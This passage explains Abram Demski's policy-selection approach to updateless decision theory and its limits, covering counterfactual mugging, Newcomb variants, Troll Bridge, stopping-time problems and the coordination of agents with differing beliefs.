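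The method handles counterfactual mugging when Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss. If the agent's early beliefs are too crude to determine the fact, it chooses a policy of paying, for the same reason an updateless agent does when Omega tosses a coin.

Choosing a policy early also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor did, so it is tempted to take both boxes whatever it finds. But if the predictor has enough time to follow the early choice of policy, its prediction depends on that choice. The agent therefore does best to choose the policy of taking one box and to follow it even after working out the prediction.

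Dai's copies could also coordinate this way. They would share early beliefs and a tie-breaking rule, so both could choose "return A on 1 and B on 2" and then read their own numbers. This works only if the list includes such a policy. It can also fail if the copies have different amounts of computing time, because their early beliefs may then differ and lead them to different policies. Demski expects that behaviour between agents would change dramatically if they ran their inductors for different lengths of time before choosing.

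### When to stop thinking and choose

How well this works therefore depends on how long the agent thinks before it chooses a policy. Its beliefs are still chaotic if it stops too early, but if it stops too late, it already knows the facts it should have been updateless about.

In one of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. The method works if the agent chooses its policy before it knows it exists. If its early beliefs already include its existence, it has no reason to choose a policy of planting.

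Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on when to stop. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use even earlier beliefs to decide how to use the early ones. That would let the agent reconsider its stopping time, but someone would still have to decide when the earlier beliefs were good enough.

Demski thinks no choice of stopping time would work in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent in this problem occasionally takes a random action to learn what happens. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses as part of this exploration, so crossing on purpose is safe.

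The agent can still convince itself not to cross. Suppose it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then never cross on purpose, so if it did cross, it would be exploring and the bridge would blow up. The agent has thus shown that if it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing is dangerous and crosses only when exploring. Choosing its policy earlier only delays the problem, because the time allowed for early beliefs still grows, and those beliefs will eventually reflect the proof. Demski sketched this argument but had not checked it in detail.

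He was also dissatisfied that the agent is locked into its policy once it has chosen it. A clever policy might detect a better one and imitate it, but nothing guarantees this. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski calls a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. He studies the conditions under which one moment of an agent would trust another, including moments that do not belong to the same agent over time.

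Demski went further in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). He had hoped that updateless agents would cooperate, either by choosing policies that reward cooperation or by treating their own cooperation as evidence that others would cooperate. He now thought neither idea would work without a conceptual breakthrough, and suspected the problem was connected to the theory's difficulties with uncertainty about mathematics. Choosing a policy early can coordinate copies that start with the same beliefs, but on his account updateless decision theory still lacks a way to coordinate agents that start with different beliefs.
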